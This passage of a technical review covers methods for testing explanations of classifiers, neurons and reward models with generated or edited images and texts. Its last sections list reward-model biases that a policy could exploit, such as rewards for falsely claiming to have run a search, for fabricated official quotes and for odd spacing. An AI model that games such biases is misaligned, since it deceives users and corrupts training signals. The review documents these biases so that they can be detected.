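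The filtered average also uses the same generated images both to choose the hypotheses and to score them. A mediocre hypothesis can pass the filter because its images happen to favour it, and those same images then inflate its score. Scoring the chosen hypotheses on new images would remove this bias with little extra computation.

### Keeping the best of many versions

Lad and colleagues apply the same kind of test to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They test a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to any image. The study covers 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes and textures.

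The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and found the 15 that activated each neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, described each of these photographs in detail and wrote a hypothesis from the descriptions. To test the hypothesis, the researchers ranked the twin's response to each generated image against its responses to all 1.2 million photographs. An image above the 95th percentile activates the neuron more strongly than 95% of the photographs do.

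A V1 neuron may respond to an edge only at a particular tilt. An exact angle is hard to specify in words, and an image generator can't reliably draw it. Lad and colleagues therefore made many versions of each image, rotated by any angle, shifted by up to 1.5% and scaled by up to 10%, and kept the version to which the neuron responded most strongly.

This search helps any image, including one that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. A random photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. If someone tries *k* independent photographs and keeps the best, the chance that it exceeds the 95th percentile is

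$$1-0.95^{k}$$

which is 54% for 15 photographs and 92% for 50. Rotated copies of one picture resemble each other, so they raise the chance by less than independent photographs would, but nobody can calculate by how much. The solution is to run the same search on random images and see how often it succeeds.

Lad and colleagues did this with random natural photographs. They also wrote separate hypotheses about what suppresses a neuron, based on the photographs with the weakest responses, and tested these by looking for unusually low responses:

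| | Hypothesis images | Random images, same transformations |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The random images show that rotating and shifting a picture cannot produce these results alone, but the control probably did not repeat the step of choosing the best of 15 images. According to the paper, the hypothesis figures are for the best of the 15 images generated for each neuron. If the control had also kept the best of 15 random photographs, that photograph would have passed the 95th percentile for about 54% of neurons, even without any rotation. The control rates were far lower, at 8.8% and 8.1%.

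If the hypotheses alone had this advantage, the gap at the 95th percentile is smaller than it looks. The results at the 99th percentile are affected much less, since the best of 15 unrotated random photographs would pass for only about 14% of neurons. The result for suppression in V1 is the weakest, because its 56.6% pass rate would be hardly better than that of 15 random photographs.

No monkey has seen the generated images, so a confirmed hypothesis is about the digital twin. The researchers kept only neurons that the twin predicted fairly well, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. They also point out that the language model, the image generator and the twin may share biases because their training data overlap heavily with ImageNet. Random photographs go through the same twin, so these biases cannot explain the whole difference between the photographs and the generated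 images. The hypotheses might still fail on drawings or scientific images.

### When the images come before the description

Generated images can also be used to find a hypothesis. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no photographs. An optimiser adjusts the words of a prompt until the resulting images strongly activate a chosen class of the target classifier. The system then makes 50 such images, and a language model captions them. A second copy of that model reads the captions and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

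Across 30 ImageNet classes, images from the optimised prompts activated the intended class about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for images from prompts containing only the class name. The difference was larger, at 63% against 43%, for classes linked to misleading features such as backgrounds.

These high scores are no evidence that the report is correct, because the system selected the images for their high scores and the description came afterwards. A cue in the report could merely accompany the real cause, like "water" for the boat classifier. Human raters gave DEXTER's reports on two age classifiers an average of 4 out of 5, but they already knew which biases the training data contained, so a high rating could mean only that the report matched what they expected.

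Carnemolla and colleagues also ran a small test in which they added the most prominent visual cue from each report to an image prompt, and found that the classifier's activation increased. Because the claims came before the images, the images could have contradicted them.

### What strong and weak responses show

Strong responses to images that match a description suggest that the described feature is sufficient to activate the target, at least in the kinds of scene that the generator produces. Often, though, it is more accurate to say that the feature contributes to the response. For example, a flower made a classifier about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, but the classifier still made that mistake for fewer than 1% of the flies on flowers.

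Whether a feature is necessary is a separate matter, and only images without the feature can settle it. Whether the description has the right breadth depends on near misses, meaning images that differ from a typical match in one important respect. Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron responds to dogs, and the generator usually draws labradors. The table shows how the neuron would respond if it really responded to dogs, to any furry animal, or only to dogs with floppy ears:

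| Test images | Responds to dogs | Responds to furry animals | Responds to floppy-eared dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labradors | strong | strong | strong |
| Cars and buildings | weak | weak | weak |
| Cats and foxes | weak | strong | weak |
| Huskies | strong | strong | weak |

A test with labradors and a control set of cars and buildings would confirm the hypothesis in all three cases. The cats and foxes show whether the neuron responds only to dogs. The huskies show whether "dogs" is too broad a description, because they are dogs without floppy ears. A control set of random photographs will contain a few such images by chance, but they barely affect an average over thousands of pictures.

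Ji and colleagues calculate the activation rate only from images generated to show the feature, and use existing images only to set the threshold. The rate can therefore be used to reject a description whose images fail to activate the neuron, but a description that is too narrow can get a perfect score. For the neuron in the first column, "Labradors" would score as well as "dogs", and probably better, because it leaves the generator less room to draw something else.

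The suppression hypotheses in the monkey study do not solve this problem, because they make a separate claim about which features should lower the response. If a neuron responds to eyes and bare sky suppresses it, pictures of sky cannot show whether the neuron needs an eye or would respond to any glossy, round object.

The low-scoring images in Li and colleagues' crosswalk test come closer, because they still show pedestrians. Testing the breadth of that claim would also require images of crosswalks with unusual markings, and of roads with white stripes that are not crosswalks.

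Weak responses to matching images are harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may be false or the generator may have left out the feature or drawn it at the wrong size or angle. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the mean activation rate was 75% for a classifier of satellite images and 84% for a classifier of ordinary scenes, and the generated satellite images looked very different from real aerial photographs. A tester should at least look at the images before rejecting a hypothesis.

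Near misses are the hardest images to generate. A new picture of "the same street without the crosswalk" will usually show a different street, with different people and light. To avoid this, a tester can start from one photograph and remove only the crosswalk.

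## How do edits to existing images measure a feature's effect?

If the detector's score drops after an editor removes the crosswalk from a photograph, the missing crosswalk is probably the reason. Averaging the change in score over many photographs gives the causal concept effect (CaCE).

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) introduced this measure in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They drew the images themselves, so they could switch a bar's colour without changing its position or width. The network gave the same answer for both colours, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, an older method that scores concepts using a network's internal activations, gave colour a score of 1.0, probably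 because colour and orientation were correlated in the data.

Photographs are harder to edit this precisely. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model on the classifier's own training images and used it to generate each picture with and without the concept. They warned that such a model can learn correlations in its training data and draw cars when asked for bicycles. Their definition of CaCE therefore includes the process that makes the images. Pasting the same cut-out car into every scene may affect a classifier differently from redrawing each scene with a car in it. A reported CaCE describes the classifier and the editing method together, which matters for the scores below.

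### From flipped decisions to candidate rules

GIFT builds hypotheses from small changes that flip a classifier's decision, then tests those hypotheses with CaCE. Zablocki and colleagues released a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The method has five stages.

The first stage uses the classifier's weights to search for changes that flip the decision, so it would not work on a model that people can only query. For scenes with several objects, the researchers used OCTET, which represents a picture as a set of blobs that it can move, recolour, add or delete.

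The second stage describes the changes in captions, and in the third, a language model proposes candidate rules from the captions. The model receives the classes only as "0" and "1", so it cannot base a rule on their names. The fourth stage tests the rules, and the fifth combines them and tests the combinations.

Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on 12 classifiers with known rules. The language model proposed the true rule for 11 of them when it received captions describing the change between the two images in each pair, but for only 4 when it received a separate description of each image. These scenes can contain up to ten objects, so the one that changed is easy to miss in a full description. With change captions, three pairs were usually enough. In driving scenes, where the captions were long and sometimes mentioned changes that had not happened, the method needed about 20 pairs.

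The early stages also limit which rules can be tested. The captioning model for the simple scenes could not describe changes in shape or size, so the researchers left out rules about them. The success rate of 11 out of 12 therefore applies only to rules about colour and material.

### A cheap filter before the edits

Before any editing, GIFT's correlational filter checks whether the concept and the classifier's decision go together in existing images. A vision-language model answers whether each image contains the concept *c*, and the classifier supplies its decision *y*. The researchers then calculate what they call directed information (DI):

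$$\mathrm{DI}(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)},\qquad I(c;y)=\sum_{c,y}p(c,y)\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

The entropy *H*(*c*) measures how uncertain someone would be about whether an image contains the concept. It is one bit if half the images contain the concept. The mutual information *I*(*c*; *y*) measures how much learning the classifier's decision reduces this uncertainty. DI is therefore 0 if the decision gives no information about the concept and 1 if the decision is enough to tell whether the image contains it.

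In the earlier example of 200 boat photos, half showed water, so *H*(*c*) is one bit. The mutual information between water and the label "boat" is 0.53 bits, which gives a DI of 53%. For a visible hull, DI is 100%. On photographs of faces, GIFT tested every concept with a DI of at least 15%. Water would pass that threshold even though it has no effect on the classifier.

### Adding the concept and removing it

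For the main test, Zablocki and colleagues took 200 images for each classifier, 100 from each class. An editor adds the concept to every image that lacks it and removes it from every image that has it. Let *M*(*x*) be the classifier's decision, either 0 or 1, and let *x*⁺ᶜ and *x*⁻ᶜ be the image after adding or removing the concept. The individual causal effect (ICE) is

$$\mathrm{ICE}_c(x)=\begin{cases}M(x^{+c})-M(x) & \text{if } c \text{ is absent from } x\\[2pt] M(x)-M(x^{-c}) & \text{if } c \text{ is present in } x\end{cases}$$

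In both cases this is the decision with the concept minus the decision without it. CaCE is the average over all the images:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_c=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\mathrm{ICE}_c(x)$$

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when an image contains a red metal object, and the hypothesis is that it detects red objects. A test on six images might go like this:

| Original image | Edit | Decision with a red object | Decision without one | Effect |
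|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal ball | remove it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red metal cube | remove it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red rubber ball | remove it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing red | add a red metal cube | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing red | add a red rubber ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing red | add a red rubber cube | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CaCE of "red object" is 3/6, or 50%. For the hypothesis "red metal object", the editor would remove the metal ball and the metal cube from their images and add a red metal object to the other four. All six decisions would change, so the CaCE would be 100%.

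Effects can also be negative. If the classifier had wrongly labelled the last image 1 before the edit and 0 afterwards, the effect would be −1 and the CaCE of "red object" would fall to 2/6. An average near zero can mean that the edits changed nothing, or that they changed many decisions in opposite directions. To tell these apart, the 2025 revision of GIFT adds an estimate of the "probability of necessary and sufficient cause" (PNS), which is the share of images whose decision changed in the predicted direction. In the example, PNS stays at 3/6. The difference between PNS and CaCE is the share of images whose decision changed in the opposite direction.

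The first preprint took the absolute value of the average, because someone who doesn't know what the classes mean can't say in advance whether a concept's effect should be positive or negative. The revision keeps the sign of the average.

### Twelve classifiers with known rules

The researchers trained the 12 classifiers on scenes in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of coloured balls, cubes and cylinders on a plain background. For each of six rules, such as "contains a cyan object", they trained a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer (ViT). The language model proposed one to six candidate rules per classifier. A trial counted as a success if the true rule had the highest CaCE.

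The true rules received these scores:

| True rule | CaCE, ResNet-34 | CaCE, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Purple object | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Cyan object | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| Red metal object | 61.6% (combined by hand) | 70.7% |
| Rubber object | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| Metal object | 24.2% | 37.4% |

Whenever the language model proposed the true rule, that rule ranked first. This is good evidence for the ranking, although for two of the ResNets the true rule was the only candidate.

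### Why a true rule can score 24%

The classifiers were between 96.3% and 99.3% accurate, so a perfect editor would give all these rules a CaCE close to 100%. "Metal object" got 24.2% on the ResNet, which means only about 48 of the 200 edits changed the decision. The PNS was also 24.2%, so none of the edits changed it in the wrong direction.

The vision-language model detected metal well, since the DI between metal and the classifier's decisions was 88.9%. The problem must lie mostly in the edits or in how the classifier responds to edited pictures. CLEVR objects come in eight colours but only two materials, so a scene with any metal objects probably has several, while a scene with a purple object often has only one. The classifier will output 1 until every metal object is gone. If an editor removes each object 80% of the time, it will remove all the metal objects from 80% of scenes that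 have one, but from only 41% of scenes that have four.

At least half of the additions must have failed too, because CaCE would have been about 50% if every addition had worked and every removal had failed. The editor could draw metal well enough when the instruction also named a colour, as the 70.7% for "red metal object" shows. Perhaps the vaguer instruction "a metal object" produced surfaces that the classifier did not recognise as metal.

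The size of a CaCE is therefore weak evidence by itself of how much a concept matters to a classifier. A concept that completely decides the output can score 24% if it is hard to edit. A partial cause can score higher if it is easy to edit, as "red object" did with 42.9% for the ResNet that looks for red metal objects, though it was only half of the rule. A tester could calibrate the editor on cases with a known answer. For example, Zablocki and colleagues generated their scenes with the 3D program Blender, so a tester could render some of them again without the metal objects and compare the result with the editor's.

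Ranking several candidates for one classifier is safer, but their scores can still be close. For the ViT trained on "metal object", the true rule scored 37.4% and "red metal object" scored 36.4%, a difference of about two images. The narrower rule scores well because every red metal object is also a metal object, so adding one to a scene without metal changes the decision. If half the scenes had no metal, it would score at least 50% even with a perfect editor. The filter separated the two rules much better, with a DI of 83.4% for "metal object" and 14.7% for "red metal object". However, correlation is unusually informative in these scenes because colours and materials vary freely, with no confound like the water around the boats. It makes sense to check both scores before choosing a rule.

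### Combining partial rules

The one failure among the 12 was the ResNet trained on "red metal object". The language model proposed "red object", with a CaCE of 42.9%, and "metal object", with 11.6%. When the researchers combined these by hand into "red metal object", the score rose to 61.6%, while "red object or metal object" scored 17%. The researchers knew the answer in advance, but someone who didn't could have found it by comparing the scores of the same two combinations.

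The rise has the same cause as in the six-image example. An editor instructed to add "a red object" sometimes draws a rubber one, which leaves the decision unchanged, and an editor instructed to add "a metal object" usually draws one that isn't red. Only the combined instruction reliably produces the red metal object that the classifier responds to.

Faces give a less tidy picture. Zablocki and colleagues applied GIFT to a classifier that labels celebrity portraits "old" or "young". These are some of the results in the 2025 revision:

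| Concept | DI | CaCE |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 2.0% |
| Wrinkles on the forehead | 26.4% | 6.5% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 61.4% | 24.6% |
| Glasses and both kinds of wrinkles | 65.6% | 26.8% |

The hairline had the highest DI of any single concept but almost no measured effect. Glasses had the largest effect, probably because glasses are correlated with age in the training data. The PNS for glasses was 16.0%, so about 4.5% of the edits changed the decision in the wrong direction.

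The differences between the small scores, and so the order of those concepts, probably mean little. The hairline's CaCE was 6.5% in the first preprint and 2.0% in a later version of the analysis, with the same DI.

Glasses and a receding hairline together scored 24.6%, about 11 points more than the sum of their separate scores. A simple explanation is that CaCE here counts only changes in the final decision. Suppose the classifier answers "old" when an internal score passes 0.5, a young face starts at 0.2, and glasses and a receding hairline add 0.2 each. Either edit alone raises the score to 0.4 and has no measured effect, but both together raise it to 0.6 and flip the decision. Zablocki and colleagues concluded from the low single-concept scores that the classifier does not rely heavily on any one concept. That may be right, but the test would give the same result for a classifier that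 gave each concept real weight but needed two of them to change its decision.

Using the classifier's score instead of its decision avoids this problem. The definition by Goyal and colleagues allows any output between 0 and 1. Penzel (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property*, changes a property in small steps. In a cat-and-dog example, the researcher gradually darkens the fur or the background and tracks the outputs of three networks. One was trained on unbiased data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The resulting curve shows where the prediction flips and how far the output moved before that.

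### A planted bias in driving scenes

The CLEVR classifiers were meant to follow their rules. For a more realistic test, Zablocki and colleagues used a classifier that predicts from a dashboard photograph whether a car can turn right. The researchers who trained it had deliberately introduced a flaw by labelling images with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right". GIFT was given no information about this flaw.

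The language model listed 13 concepts that might explain "cannot turn right", including wet roads, pedestrians and a bright dashboard. Three did well in the editing test. "Dense traffic" had a CaCE of 51%, "dense traffic in the left lane" 45%, and "dense traffic close to the car" 27%.

The list includes the planted bias, and a developer who saw it there would have good reason to investigate. But it ranked second, behind "dense traffic", a broader claim that seems harmless. An editor that adds dense traffic will usually put some of it in the left lane, so the bias alone could produce much of the 51%. The obvious next test is to add traffic everywhere except the left lane. If the decision rarely changed, the bias would explain the score for "dense traffic".

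This experiment also shows why the correlational filter should be lenient. In the first preprint, the planted bias had a DI of only 10.3%. "Dense traffic close to the car" had the highest DI of the three, at 14.0%, but the lowest CaCE. A 15% cutoff, like the one used for faces, would have rejected all three before any editing.

The researchers tried several shortcuts. When they gave the language model only the class names and asked for possible biases, it never suggested the left lane. Captioning each image separately also failed. In an earlier study, 35% of the people who looked at counterfactual images themselves missed the bias. About two thirds therefore found it without captions, a language model or CaCE, so a good part of GIFT's success here comes from the counterfactual images. The experiment used only one classifier with one planted bias, so it does not show how often the method would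 miss a bias.

Zablocki and colleagues also had a language model propose new combinations using the DI and CaCE scores from earlier rounds, but found the results unsatisfactory. People chose the combinations in their experiments.

### Ranking a long list of attributes

GIFT edits images twice, once to find hypotheses and once to test them. DiffEx, from *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024), needs only one round of edits, because its list of attributes does not depend on the classifier. A vision-language model generates a hierarchy of attributes from a few images of a domain, such as faces or birds. For example, "mouth features" might include "beard", which includes "goatee". An image editor then adds the attributes to sample images.

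Testing every attribute and every combination would take too long, so DiffEx searches the hierarchy from the top. For each attribute *s*, it calculates the classifier's average score *C* for the chosen class after the editor *g* has added the attribute to *N* images:

$$f(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C\big(g(x_i,s)\big)$$

It keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring attributes above a threshold, replaces each with more specific versions, and keeps only the versions that score higher than their parent. For example, if "beard" raises the score for "old" and "goatee" raises it further, the method keeps "goatee".

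The formula does not subtract the original images' average, but this does not affect the ranking. The search tests every attribute on the same images, so the subtraction would lower every score by the same amount. It therefore ranks attributes by their average effect when the editor adds them, and does not test the effect of removing them.

Kazimi and colleagues also describe a measure of influence taken from StylEx, an earlier method. It averages the size of the change in the classifier's score and ignores the direction:

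$$I(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f(x_i',y)-f(x_i,y)\right|$$

Here *f*(*x*, *y*) is the classifier's score for class *y*, and *x′* is the edited image. This measure ignores the direction of each change, so it can mislead in cases where CaCE would not. If an edit raises the score by 2 for half the images and lowers it by 2 for the other half, the influence is 2 but the average effect is 0. An editor that slightly blurs every image would give every attribute some influence, even if none of them mattered. Testing an edit that should be irrelevant would show how much of the measured influence is noise.

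A search from the top can also drop a branch too early. If most beards have no effect on a classifier but one style has a large effect, "beard" may fall below the threshold, and the search will never reach that style.

Kazimi and colleagues applied DiffEx to classifiers of faces, animals, food, clothing, places, plant diseases and retinal scans. DiffEx listed more attributes, and more specific ones, than StylEx, which needs a new image generator for each classifier and a person to name what each edit changed. For leaves, DiffEx found vein colour as well as leaf colour. A longer list is useful, but it isn't evidence that the classifier uses those attributes in unedited images, and it would probably omit an odd dependency such as the left-lane bias.

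### Measuring influence without editing images

Many of these problems come from the editor. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents FaithTrace, which avoids using an editor by changing the classifier's internal representation of the image.

A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector *z*, and then calculates a score *g*꜀(*z*) for each class *c*. FaithTrace needs to know which change in *z* corresponds to a phrase such as "orange plumage". For this it uses CLIP, the model that measures how well texts and images match. The researchers fit a simple map, *h*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*, that converts the classifier's feature vectors into CLIP's format. They can then calculate how similar an image's features are to a phrase, and in which direction *z* would have to move to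 make them more similar. They scale this direction to length 1 and call it *v̂*. The influence of the phrase is the rate at which the class score rises when *z* moves in that direction:

$$\nabla_z g_c(z)^{\top}\,\hat v$$

Suppose *z* has only two numbers, and the score for "brambling", a kind of finch, rises by 3 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. If "orange plumage" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), its influence is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. If "birdseed" has the direction (0, 1), its influence is −1. FaithTrace calculates this influence for each phrase in a list written by two language models and returns the phrases with the highest values. For a real photograph of a brambling, it returned "orange mottled plumage", while two earlier methods described the seeds on the ground.

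Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods by the average influence of their best phrase. On a ResNet-50, FaithTrace scored 0.060, compared with 0.031 for TEXTER, the strongest earlier method, and −0.041 for random phrases. The low score for random phrases is reassuring because it shows that not every text scores well. The lead over TEXTER is much less informative, because FaithTrace chooses phrases for their high influence and so should win when influence is the measure. The researchers also moved the features by larger amounts and recorded the change in the classifier's confidence, but they moved them along the same directions.

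FaithTrace intervenes on activations, as Huang and colleagues do when they swap neuron values. It can show that moving the features in a certain direction raises the score for "brambling", but it relies on CLIP to determine whether orange feathers in a photograph move the features in that direction. CLIP learned from pictures and captions in which many things occur together, so its direction for "orange plumage" may also partly represent "small bird on the ground". FaithTrace would then credit the phrase "orange plumage" with the effects of both. Moving the features in a given direction might also yield feature vectors that no real image produces.

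The method is still a good way to shorten a long list of phrases, because it can score them quickly without generated images. Researchers could then test the phrases with the highest influence using an image editor, which would recolour the bird's feathers and leave the seeds unchanged.

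## How are texts written or rewritten to test a claim?

Text is easier to edit than a photograph. A language model can change one sentence of an answer and copy the rest word for word, so two versions of a text can differ much less than two versions of a photograph. The model can also write new text from a description.

### Writing text to fit a description

In 2023, OpenAI scored its neuron explanations by having GPT-4 predict activations on existing text. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), which tests a description on new text. SASC can describe anything that turns text into a single number, such as a neuron's average activation over a sentence.

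SASC first runs the target on the three-word phrases in a collection of text. It takes 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest responses, and GPT-3 suggests five descriptions of what they have in common. For each description, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that do not. If *f* is the target, the score of a description is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)]-\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

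Text⁺ stands for the sentences that fit the description, Text⁻ for the others, and *σ_f* for the standard deviation of the target's responses to the original collection. If the target's responses average 5 on the fitting sentences and 1 on the others, and *σ_f* is 2, the score is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. SASC returns the description with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues tested how often SASC gives the right answer by building 54 targets that each respond to a known topic, such as mathematics or sports. SASC recovered 88% of the topics, compared with 75% for GPT-3's summaries without the scoring step. When the researchers added heavy noise to the responses used to produce the summaries, SASC recovered 68% and the summaries alone 46%. They added no noise to the scoring step, so this result shows that scoring can compensate for a poor list of candidates, but not that it works on a noisy target.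 SASC's accuracy also fell to 67% when the phrases came from a randomly chosen collection, because a text without mathematics is unlikely to suggest a description about mathematics.

Some of SASC's incorrect descriptions were close to the truth. For a target that responded to derogatory language, it returned "negative language and criticism". Ten sentences of harsh criticism would probably activate such a target much more than ten neutral ones, so a description that is too broad can still score high.

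Singh and colleagues also scored descriptions that people had written for components of BERT, an older language model. SASC's descriptions scored higher 61% of the time, but each was the best of five candidates by this same score, while each component had only one human description.

### Testing an explanation on the brain

When the target is a model of something else, a description can fit the model and still be wrong about the thing it models. The monkey study had this problem because it never showed the generated images to monkeys. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did the equivalent test for language by presenting generated text to people.

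Three people listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The researchers divided each brain into cubes 2.6 mm wide, called voxels. For each voxel, they trained a model that used a language model's activations on the same words to predict the voxel's signal. SASC, now using GPT-4, wrote short explanations of these predictive models, such as "food preparation".

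GPT-4 then wrote stories of 17 paragraphs, one for each of 17 voxels in a participant's brain. Each paragraph's prompt gave the explanation for its voxel as the main subject, along with some phrases that had produced high predictions for that voxel. The participants returned to the scanner and read the stories. For each voxel, the researchers compared the average response during its own paragraph with the average during the others. This design needs no separate control text, since each paragraph is a control for the other 16 voxels.

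A permutation test checks whether chance could produce such a difference. It repeats the comparison many times with randomly chosen paragraphs in place of the matching ones, and the p-value is the share of repeats that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-values were 0.020 and 0.009 for two participants, and below 0.00001 for the third, who had read six stories instead of two. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph; about half would be expected to if the explanations were useless. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and the researchers estimated that the maximum achievable for a typical voxel was 0.4 to 0.7.

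These voxels were relatively easy cases because the researchers had picked them from those whose explanations looked most reliable. The phrases in the prompts also made the stories more specific than the explanations alone would have. The paragraphs raised the response of other voxels with the same explanations too, but by 0.14 standard deviations instead of 0.19.

The second scan was needed to reveal the failures in the other ten voxels. GPT-4 had followed the explanations, and the predictive models had responded to most of the paragraphs as expected. Antonello and colleagues conclude that the failures must come largely from the predictive models, which had learned from a limited and noisy set of recordings. An explanation can therefore describe the model correctly but be wrong about the brain. The researchers had built two predictive models for each voxel, using different language models,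 and the voxels for which the two agreed tended to respond more strongly to their paragraphs. Disagreement between the two models was therefore a warning sign available before the scan.

New text can also separate features that usually occur together. Three brain regions respond to descriptions of places, and the first set of stories activated all three. The researchers then looked for explanations specific to a single region and had GPT-4 write stories that, for example, included place names but left out directions. In one participant, stories with place names activated one region more than the other two. Stories about "unappetizing foods" most strongly activated a second region, which is odd because that region is known for responding to scenes. Stories based on the third region's explanation, "spatial positioning & directions", still activated all three.

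A successful explanation may still be too narrow or too broad. One explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain is specific to birthdays and think a more general subject, such as social gatherings, is more plausible. Stories about weddings and dinner parties could settle whether the broader explanation is right.

### Rewriting answers for a reward model

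In their study of reward models, Wang and colleagues rewrite existing answers, which gives a closer comparison than two paragraphs about different subjects would. They tell the rewriter to add the named feature with as few changes as possible and to leave any mistakes or harmful content alone. If the rewriter also corrected an error, the reward might rise because of the correction rather than the feature.

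The bias strength of a feature *A* is the average difference in reward between the two versions:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x,y^{i}_{A=1})-R(x,y^{i}_{A=0})\big]$$

Here *x* is the user's prompt, and *y* with *A* = 1 or *A* = 0 is the answer with or without the feature. This is the causal concept effect (CaCE) with a reward as the response. Rewards have no natural unit, but the model in this study, Skywork-V2-8B, is a Bradley–Terry model, which means that a difference Δ between two rewards corresponds to a predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer:

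$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

A difference of 0 corresponds to 50%, a difference of 1 to 73%, and a difference of 2.5 to 92%.

The opposing judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its win rate *J*(*A*) is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the feature, with ties counting as half. A feature counts as a bias when *R*(*A*) > 0 and *J*(*A*) < 0.5, which strictly shows only that two models disagree. The researchers use the judge as a cheap substitute for people, and they publish example pairs so that readers can check that the rewritten answers are worse.

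The result of a test can depend on which prompts it uses. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, the reward model strongly preferred answers with lists, but it showed no such preference on 512 mixed prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for biases separately in 20 narrow topics, such as Python debugging, conspiracy theories and ideas for TikTok videos.

To save money, they usually treated the original answer as the version without the feature. This is reasonable if the original lacks the feature. For 15 of the 17 features that reached the final test, at least 83% of the original answers did. But when users asked about conspiracy theories, 33% of the original answers already praised vigilance as "responsible skepticism". In those pairs both versions have the feature, so the measured effect is probably about a third too small.

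### Improving a hypothesis in rounds

The first wording of a hypothesis is often not the best one, so Wang and colleagues use an evolutionary search. It starts with 64 candidate features for a topic and measures the bias strength and judge win rate of each on a small batch of prompts. It keeps about 16 candidates, has a language model write four variations of each, and repeats the process. After five rounds, the search has tested about 320 features.

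Each candidate has two scores, so there is no single ranking. The search favours candidates on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other candidate beats on both scores. A larger increase in reward is better, and so is a lower judge win rate. Suppose three candidates raise the reward by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and have judge win rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The third is off the frontier because the second raises the reward more and has a lower win rate. The first and second are both on the frontier.

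The bias toward extra spaces went through these steps:

| Step | Feature | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps from one word to the next | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after every word | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model gave lower scores to texts with typing errors or doubled words, so neither was a bias. The search probably kept these features because the judge penalized them even more. If it had kept only features that raised the reward, it would have dropped this line of features before reaching spacing. The fall from 0.91 to 0.41 in the last step may not mean much, since each step used a new batch of at most 32 prompts.

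Triple spacing is also an unusually clean edit because find and replace can make it without changing a word. Wang and colleagues tested it on 240 prompts from each topic and found the preference in most, but not all, of the topics where users wanted ordinary conversational text.

### Ten of seventeen

The researchers validated the candidates that survived the search on new prompts, using three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). A single rewriter might consistently make some other change when adding the feature, and the reward model might respond to that change. After the significance tests, the researchers removed duplicates and harmless features by hand. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics, including ending coding answers with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search, and presenting TikTok ideas in long paragraphs.

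On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 hypothesised effects were significant for both the reward model and the judge. This test was stricter than the validation step because each effect had to appear separately with at least two of the three rewriters. The other seven hypotheses are therefore unconfirmed but not necessarily false.

Wang and colleagues tested only one family of reward models, but the general problem is probably not limited to one developer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted.

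### When a confirmed bias is part of a larger one

One of the 17 candidates came from questions about made-up events. It described answers that include a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one pair, the original answer says only that it cannot provide information about a newspaper's publication history. The rewritten answer adds that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", said the claim was false.

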